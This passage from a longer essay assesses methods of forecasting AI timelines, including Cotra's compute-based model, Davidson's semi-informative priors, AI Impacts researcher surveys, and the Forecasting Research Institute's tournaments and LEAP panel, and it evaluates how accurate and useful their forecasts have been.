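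Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's result hardly changes if we drop every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days. Much of the dispute over worms and genomes was therefore about less important inputs.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had thought about least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow, well-measured task than on something nobody has built. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and that it is slowest on easy ones, such as matching the 2012 program, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Halving every 16 months means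 improving only about 1.7 times a year, which was already too low, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further.

Yudkowsky had also pointed to this input in his test against the past. He was right that a small, steady discount understated how much researchers would learn, although he has so far been wrong that AI would need a different approach.

The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, partly because Cotra used a single value for some important growth rates instead of a range.

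In 2023 another Open Philanthropy researcher, Tom Davidson, published a version that also allows for AI speeding up AI research, with a median date of 2043. With Epoch AI's newer figures, the same model gives 2030, and Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now generally center on the 2030s. These dates have better support than Moravec's because people have been able to check the growth rates behind them. However, the analyst who updated Davidson's model in 2025 already knew that AI was ahead of schedule, so the new result does not test the method. It also remains a guess how much calculation human-level AI requires.

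### Davidson's calculation from ignorance

Two years earlier, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to answer the question with almost no information about AI. Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that does virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost, and asks how likely this person should think it is by the end of 2036. The answer is a prior, a starting probability that other evidence should then change.

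Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for using past sunrises alone to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that this chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. After 64 years without success, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, when even Simon's forecast had allowed twenty.

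Davidson therefore kept the yearly trials but chose a lower starting chance. In his preferred version, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, it falls to 1/(N + n) after n failed years, because continued failure suggests that the problem is hard.

The chance of failure in the next year is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n), and in the year after that it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). To get the chance of m more failures in a row, we multiply m of these fractions together. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before it, which leaves

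chance of m more failures = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's best guess for N was 300, which means an even chance of success within the first 299 years. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without success, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. The formula gives a 16/379 chance of success in those 16 years, or about 4%.

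At the end of 2026, with 70 failed years and ten remaining, the same calculation gives a chance of 10/379, or about 2.6%. The drop is almost entirely due to there being fewer years left, since the chance for the next single year has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370. During those six years, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that outperform people in parts of mathematics. These years enter the formula only as six more failures, so the result would be the same if AI had not improved at all.

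Davidson lists as a weakness of his method that it leaves out all evidence of how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is approaching. In 2021 he thought that this evidence should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near it. In 2026 the evidence should surely raise that probability. A prior like this is most useful when people know little else, and they now know far too much about AI to treat 2.6% as a serious estimate.

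The formula is still a good reply to the claim that decades of failure show AGI is extremely unlikely soon. With N = 300, the first 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. If a problem will probably take centuries, failure in the first few decades should not change anyone's mind much. A skeptic who puts the probability far below 5% has to argue that AGI looked extraordinarily difficult even before anyone tried.

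### The choice of reference class

The result depends mostly on N, which cannot be estimated from AGI's own record because every attempt so far has failed. Davidson instead estimated N from reference classes. This method faces the reference class problem, because an event belongs to many classes with different success rates and no rule determines which to use.

The last column of this table comes from putting each of his starting chances into the formula.

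| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
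| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successes of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he made his cautious estimate much lower than he would have from the list alone. He used the second class as a check, supposing that researchers were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, we should expect several to arrive every decade, which seems far too many.

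The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He thought the first class was the most relevant, but even within that class, his highest figure for 2036 is more than twenty times his lowest.

He also had to decide what counts as a trial. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, and to 15% if each is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both quantities were growing so fast that many trials would fit into the next 16 years.

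The starting date matters too. Somebody could argue that people have tried to automate their work since about 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as a full failure lowers the probability to 0.2%. Davidson replied that an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one because technical progress was so slow then. That correction raises the probability to about 3%.

Davidson combined several versions, weighting them by intuition, and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

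A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, raised a more basic objection, that AI research had no clear "first trial", so giving it a probability makes no sense. Davidson's defense is that the trials do not have to be real. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances from these models were within a factor of two of those from his own. That seems a good answer to the objection, but it does not help anyone choose N.

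Cotra faced a similar problem, since her six anchors are guesses about which natural process AI training resembles. But she also used growth rates that others could measure, and within five years they had found her main mistake. No such measurement could show that N should have been 100 or 1,000.

### What a funder gains from a rough number

A funder dividing its money between new doctoral students in AI safety and experienced researchers has to make some assumption about when transformative AI will arrive, even if it never names a date. If transformative AI is five years away, funding new students does little good because few of them will finish in time, and funding experienced researchers would do more. If it is thirty years away, the students may be the better investment.

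A very rough number is enough for some of these decisions. Cotra's 8% by 2030 was a good reason to spend some money on preparing for early arrival, and 3% or 20% would have been too. But choosing between a plan suited to 2035 and one suited to 2050 requires a more accurate estimate than either report could provide.

It is harder to say which grants the reports changed. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten described Cotra's report as likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Epoch AI had heard that people were already using it in AI governance work, and believed it had influenced many safety researchers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, also on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew.

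Yudkowsky (2025) opened the online debate *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* by arguing that Open Philanthropy and its allies had used invalid reasoning to reach bad estimates of when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these estimates had controlled funding. Others disagreed. One participant thought that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrives within thirty years and the risk of disaster is above 10%, and that many of the staff believed grants could achieve more in those scenarios.

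If that is right, the funder used its forecasts sensibly. It considered the chance of early arrival, when its money would be needed most urgently, rather than planning only for the median. Still, these are the recollections of people arguing about blame, and a list of grants that would have gone elsewhere without the reports would be better evidence.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread the report's main charts on social media, because the draft might contain errors and its conclusions were not yet the funder's official view. A chart with a median of 2050 also spreads much more widely than the assumptions behind it. Somebody who saw only that year could easily have decided that there was no hurry, without learning that the report gave a 10% chance by 2031.

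But a private report would have been harder to correct. Because Cotra published her reasoning along with her date, the blogger nostalgebraist could point out how little evidence supported her figure for algorithms, years before the data showed it was wrong.

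## Surveys of AI researchers

Cotra and Davidson each worked out a date from assumptions that readers could check one at a time. Survey organizers instead ask people in the field when they expect a milestone and combine the answers. The longest-running example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, carried it out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. According to Portfolio, 2,052 of them (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

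A low response rate distorts the result only if people who reply expect different dates from people who don't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers tried to prevent this by writing to each author individually, paying respondents about $50, and giving the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to answer. But in 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia replied less often than average, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. If these researchers expect it as soon as their companies' leaders do, both gaps make the survey's dates a little later than those the field as a whole expects.

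The table shows the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each of the two strictest milestones. Respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Round | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
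| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two, which may explain part of the shift. But it used the same six venues in 2024, and the date moved another five years earlier.

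Forecasters who make full use of their evidence should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If they expect to name an earlier date next year, they have a reason to name it now. Three revisions in the same direction, one of them tiny, are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers adjust their forecasts for progress only after they have seen it.

### Tasks and occupations

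The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation shrank from 104 years in the 2022 round to 56 in the 2024 round, but only because both waits became shorter. The inconsistency between the two forecasts is not disappearing. Counting from the year of each survey, the wait for full automation was 3.7 times as long as the wait for high-level machine intelligence in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

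Early dates differ in much the same way. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. Mowshowitz called that round "full of contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*.

AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents can't differ much in their opinions. Their answers probably differ because of what they had just been thinking about. Before answering the labor question, respondents gave dates for particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over.

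A survey respondent might expect machines to outperform people at driving trucks by 2030, at surgery by 2050 and at coaching gymnasts by 2090. Asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply, she may think about AI in general and say 2045. But if she has just been thinking about coaching gymnasts, she can hardly give a date before 2090.

If many respondents reason like Carla, the later date, 2098, is the more careful answer, since "every task" includes the last task machines will master. It is not necessarily more accurate, because it depends on guesses about occupations that AI researchers may know little about. The word "occupation" may also lead respondents to consider laws and customers' preferences, even though AI Impacts tells them to consider only what is feasible.

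### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Some respondents receive three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and fill in how many years it will take to reach each one. Others receive three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and fill in a probability for each. In 2016, the median respondent who filled in years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, while the median respondent who filled in probabilities gave only a 30% chance for the same period. People with settled opinions would give consistent answers to both forms. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift the predicted dates by 10 to 15 years.

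Perhaps people asked for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of happening assume that it will happen, while people asked for its chance of happening within ten years look for reasons it won't. Either way, many respondents seem to form their forecasts while filling in the survey. AI Impacts combines answers to both forms of the question, which is better than relying on one, but the combined date still depends partly on the wording of the questions.

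The published date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies only three points, so an analyst has to fit a curve through them to estimate the probability for every other year, then combine the respondents' curves. Grace and colleagues take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year and publish the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

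Suppose five respondents put the chance of a milestone by 2042 at 90%, 80%, 30%, 30% and 20%. The mean is 50%, so the published date is 2042. But three of the five think the milestone will probably come later or never, so a headline saying that "most researchers expect" it by 2042 would be false.

The fitted curves matter most for distant dates. In December 2024, the year 2098 was more than 70 years away, well beyond the periods for which respondents gave probabilities, so the date for those respondents depends heavily on the type of curve the analyst chose.

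### The mathematics forecast

One of the milestones was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate in the 2024 round was about 2054. Todd adds that in September 2026, the month AI Impacts published this estimate, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The apparent solution came 21 months after the 2024 round, instead of the roughly 30 years researchers had expected.

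A median of 30 years still leaves a 4% chance of success in the first 21 months, if the chance is the same every year. AI Impacts asks about dozens of milestones, so one surprise of that size would be forgivable, but this one was not a fluke. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, and AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. Even the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

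Todd made the same mistake, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Many of the researchers may have expected this too, and it was a reasonable view in 2024.

Other milestones also came early, but by less. In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further). AI agents can already do both. These early arrivals don't show that the forecasts were bad, because even with good forecasts, about half of all events should happen before their median dates.

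Todd does not systematically check whether that is true across the whole list. By December 2026, events can show that a forecast of 2054 was too late but not that it was too early, so anyone who scores only the milestones that AI has already reached will find mostly forecasts that were too cautious. A fairer test would include every milestone that respondents expected by 2026, whether or not AI had reached it.

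### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experts. Kahneman had documented errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without being able to explain how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

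James Shanteau, another psychologist, had reached a similar conclusion in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists tend to perform badly. The experts who do well mostly deal with repeated, fairly predictable problems and find out when they are wrong. The others mostly have to predict human behavior, and a parole officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

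AI researchers meet these conditions in part of their work. Someone who tries a new training method on a small model may learn within hours whether it helped, and after hundreds of such trials can probably guess well which ideas are worth testing. But nobody has had practice at predicting when machines will surpass people at everything, and nobody knows which current signs suggest that this will happen soon. For much the same reason, Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts in their audit to do no better than anyone else.

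A professional can be excellent at some parts of a job and no better than a layperson at others, often without noticing where their expertise ends. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated" expertise. Some of the survey's milestones are well outside an AI researcher's work. For example, predicting when a robot will wire a house takes some knowledge of wiring as well as of robots.

Forecasters have had better feedback on their predictions since 2016, because AI now reaches new milestones every few months. Todd says he had given too little weight to a faster trend that began in 2024 and had misjudged how test scores rise. After he corrected both mistakes in late 2025, his forecasts became more accurate. Researchers could learn from their mistakes in the same way, though this will help most with forecasts for the next year or two.

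### What averaging can repair

AI Impacts accepts that the individual forecasts are poor. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is. AI Impacts hopes that the errors cancel out, as they did in 1906 when the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair in England. The middle guess was within 1% of the correct weight.

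To see when this works, suppose that each respondent's error in years has two parts, an error b that everybody shares and a personal error that is independent of everyone else's and averages out to zero. If the personal errors have a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the mean of n answers is

b² + σ²/n

If the personal errors of 1,580 respondents have a standard deviation of 30 years, they contribute only about 0.75 years to the error of the mean (30 divided by the square root of 1,580). If every forecast is also 15 years too late, the mean will be about 15 years too late, and adding respondents would not reduce that error.

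The visitors to the fair could all see the ox whose weight they were guessing, and many of them had bought or sold cattle. AI researchers cannot observe the future they are predicting, and they share many sources of error. They read the same papers, and before 2023 none of them had seen a product like ChatGPT spread. The survey invitations link to earlier rounds, so respondents can look up those predicted dates before giving their own.

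The survey provides the best evidence of shared error. AI Impacts put two nearly equivalent questions to random groups from the same population and averaged the answers within each group. If averaging removed most of the error, the two average dates should have been close together. They were 56 years apart, so at least one of them must be far off, and the number of respondents does not show which one.

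Averaging does at least prevent a journalist or minister from presenting one researcher's extreme forecast, such as 2027 or never, as the view of the field.

### What the public gains

AI Impacts admits there is little reason to think its forecasts are highly reliable. One of its two reasons for publishing them anyway is that people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Even if these probabilities are badly wrong, they refute that assumption, which was about what researchers believe.

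The other reason is that governments, like funders, have to act on some guess, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. This seems right, provided that officials use the survey to decide what deserves closer study and don't schedule anything around 2042.

Researchers who share a forecast do not necessarily agree on policy. When AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

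The public usually hears about only one or two of the survey questions, and that choice can decide the message. VentureBeat's headline about the 2023 round reported a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks within 20 years. An equally accurate headline would have reported only a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2116. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved slightly closer, while the date for full automation moved almost 30 years further away. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes its main date as "biasedly not including" the answers about labor. Putting both dates in the headline would be an easy remedy.

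Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that attention to speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. But respondents to the AI Impacts survey also worry about nearer problems. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two surveys give very different impressions, but they are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance without naming it as their main concern.

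Late publication also reduces the benefit. People who looked for AI researchers' current expectations in September 2026 found those from December 2024. An October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, reported by Playtech, found that about two-thirds believed AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. That poll used an easier milestone and a different sample, so it cannot show how far opinion has moved since 2024. To measure the change, AI Impacts would have to repeat its old questions and publish the answers within months.

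## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

AI Impacts chooses respondents for their knowledge of AI and pays them the same whether their forecasts are right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute also recruits people with a record of accurate forecasts, and it rewards accuracy. It has run two large projects that cover AI, a tournament in 2022 and a panel that began in 2025. Enough of the projects' questions now have answers to check whether these forecasters' good records on other subjects were a reason to trust them on AI.

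Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing among the most accurate 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

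The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and discussing them in teams. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and also gave prizes for good written explanations, because they wanted participants to persuade one another.

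Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored in time to award a prize. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. For long-range questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgments (Karger et al., 2022). This gives forecasters a reason to think hard, since a careful rival will probably notice the same evidence. But if most rivals are too cautious, the method rewards forecasters for being equally cautious.

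The table gives the median answers to the two main questions about AI.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Even chance of "advanced AI" by | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for "advanced AI" | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |

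Asking whether Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say that AGI exists makes the question easy to settle, but the answer depends on one man's opinion. "Advanced AI" meant a single, publicly known system that could pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, questions from many fields, job-interview programming problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Only five AI experts answered the first question and nine the second, so the 9% figure is the median of five answers.

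The superforecasters' long-range views were also less settled than they appear in the table. After the tournament, in a survey that offered no prizes, 78 of them gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only 3% that it would do so before 2100. Anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. The AI experts' answers were more inconsistent, at 15% before 2070 and 5% before 2100.

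### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce estimates both groups could accept. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, and Hadshar found that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

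The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. There were so few AI experts that one or two people changing their minds could explain that growth. The superforecasters' growing agreement is not strong evidence that they were right, since they had been reading each other's arguments for months.

One team concluded that its members disagreed because they relied on different evidence. Those who expected AI soon projected from the previous year or two, when language models had improved quickly. The others pointed to some 75 years of predictions that had mostly been too optimistic. This was the reference class problem again, and skill at estimating probabilities could not settle which class was right.

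### Rewarding an honest forecast

When a question does get an answer, organizers can score the forecast directly. The best-known method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a new law an 80% chance of passing and a strike a 30% chance of going ahead. The law passes and the workers call off the strike. The two scores are

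(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

and the average is 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The square makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the score to expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part does not depend on the reported probability, so the forecaster does best by reporting q, which makes the first part zero. Tetlock and Karger note an exception: if only the top few forecasters win large prizes, giving extreme answers can be the better strategy, because a lucky extreme forecast beats a sensible one.

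### The panel that began in 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, sends out five or six questions about once a month and will continue for at least three years. Its first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win further prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. They answer separately instead of debating in teams, and can compare their forecasts with others' when the institute publishes the results.

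The sample overrepresented people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI. They made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those the institute had set out to survey. Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. Correcting for such differences hardly changed the results.

Repeating questions to the same people avoids a problem with the AI Impacts surveys, where the forecast date can change because the respondents have changed. Sarma and colleagues hope that repeating questions will also show which experts respond best to new evidence. The institute first repeated a question in the round reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

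The superforecasters and experts mostly agreed in 2025, unlike in 2022, though the superforecasters still expected slightly less progress. Individuals differed far more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

One of the panel's most striking results came from a confusing question. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. But the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario,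 should have answered 25%. Readers pointed this out in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results AI achieved on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

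The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities together, which gives about 1 in 32,000, overstates how badly they did. If the four results were certain to occur together or not at all, the combined probability would be about 2%. That is still a bad miss, but even a good forecaster will make a few like it over a career.

A second underestimate of AI progress is harder to excuse, because LEAP's members made their forecasts in 2025, when they could already see how far AI had exceeded the forecasts from 2022. Todd, who is on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

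| Measure | Forecast in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Most people well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
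| Share of work that people do with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most people: none yet | None yet |

As with the survey's mathematics forecast, some of these comparisons could only have shown that a forecast was too slow. The forecasts for the end of 2025 are a fairer test, and AI exceeded those too. The panel forecast money and work much more accurately than test scores, and it correctly predicted that the wider economy would carry on much as before.

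An analyst at Open Philanthropy had found a similar pattern in an earlier tournament with cash prizes. Participants underestimated AI's scores on tests and overestimated most other signs of progress, though they overestimated economic ones by less. This suggests that forecasters underrate what AI can do in a test and, at times, overrate how quickly that will matter elsewhere.

### Why the skill transferred poorly

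Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters of 2022 were about as accurate as experts working within their own fields, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Their scores on AI were worse than the experts' partly because they expected less of new technology in general. The same caution helped them on other questions. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50.

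Forecasters can sensibly learn from geopolitics to expect little change, since most governments survive the year and most threatened wars do not start. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The two rules give almost the same answer to such questions but very different answers for AI, where the trend is rapid change. A habit of expecting little change, learned from hundreds of questions, therefore fails for AI.

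Even people who extended the trend could extend it in the wrong way. Todd came to think that low test scores tend to grow by multiplication, so that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 10% to 20% in a year, doubling it each year gives 80% two years later, while the more natural method of adding ten points a year gives only 40%. Todd had also doubted the faster trend since 2024, and so often made forecasts halfway between it and the old one.

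Superforecasters do better when they know the subject. LEAP asked when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a post by Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares new models with human forecasts from 2024. But in September an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a live contest in which humans finished third and fourth. Even 2028 now looks late, but superforecasters had expected faster progress than the other two groups on this question, the only AI question about their own work.

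Forecasts can be well calibrated across many subjects overall but poorly calibrated in particular ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but they were biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

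### From two years to twenty

Forecasts of AI progress over a single year can be very good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low, but most of the others were close.

Small errors matter much more over longer periods. If someone thinks a quantity doubles every year when it really triples, their forecast will be off by a factor of 1.5 after one year, which may pass for decent, and by a factor of more than 3,000 after twenty. Long-range forecasts also depend on things that forecasters can ignore when looking one year ahead, such as whether governments will restrict AI or current methods will stop working.

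In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast well in the short run did not share a view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. We therefore cannot find the best long-range forecast by asking what the most accurate participants believe, because they disagree. Short-run skill may still be useful over long periods. The tournament cannot rule this out, because nobody yet knows whose long-range estimates are right, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly.

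More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, and those answers will show how well forecasting skill lasts over eight years. Until then, a good record over one or two years is a strong reason to consult someone about next year's AI, but only a weak reason to believe a date like 2060. Karger and colleagues claimed little more than this for their methods in 2022, arguing that better forecasts would be very valuable even if they improved only for events one to five years ahead.

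A combined forecast may deserve more trust than any individual's record. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did no better than extending current trends.

### When a respected forecast is too slow

LEAP's organizers chose the kind of experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, which is an excellent reason to publish the forecasts if they are accurate. But if the forecasts underestimate the pace of AI progress, officials may delay their preparations because the best available source led them to think they had time.

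A small difference in probability can change the right decision. Suppose preparing for AGI by 2030 would cost a government $1 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrived by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%, so the government should wait if it accepts the superforecasters' 1%, but prepare if it accepts the experts' 3% or the AI experts' 9%. If 2030 passes without AGI, though, forecasts of 1% and 9% get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0081, which are almost equally good. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score and still give bad advice about the rare events that matter most.

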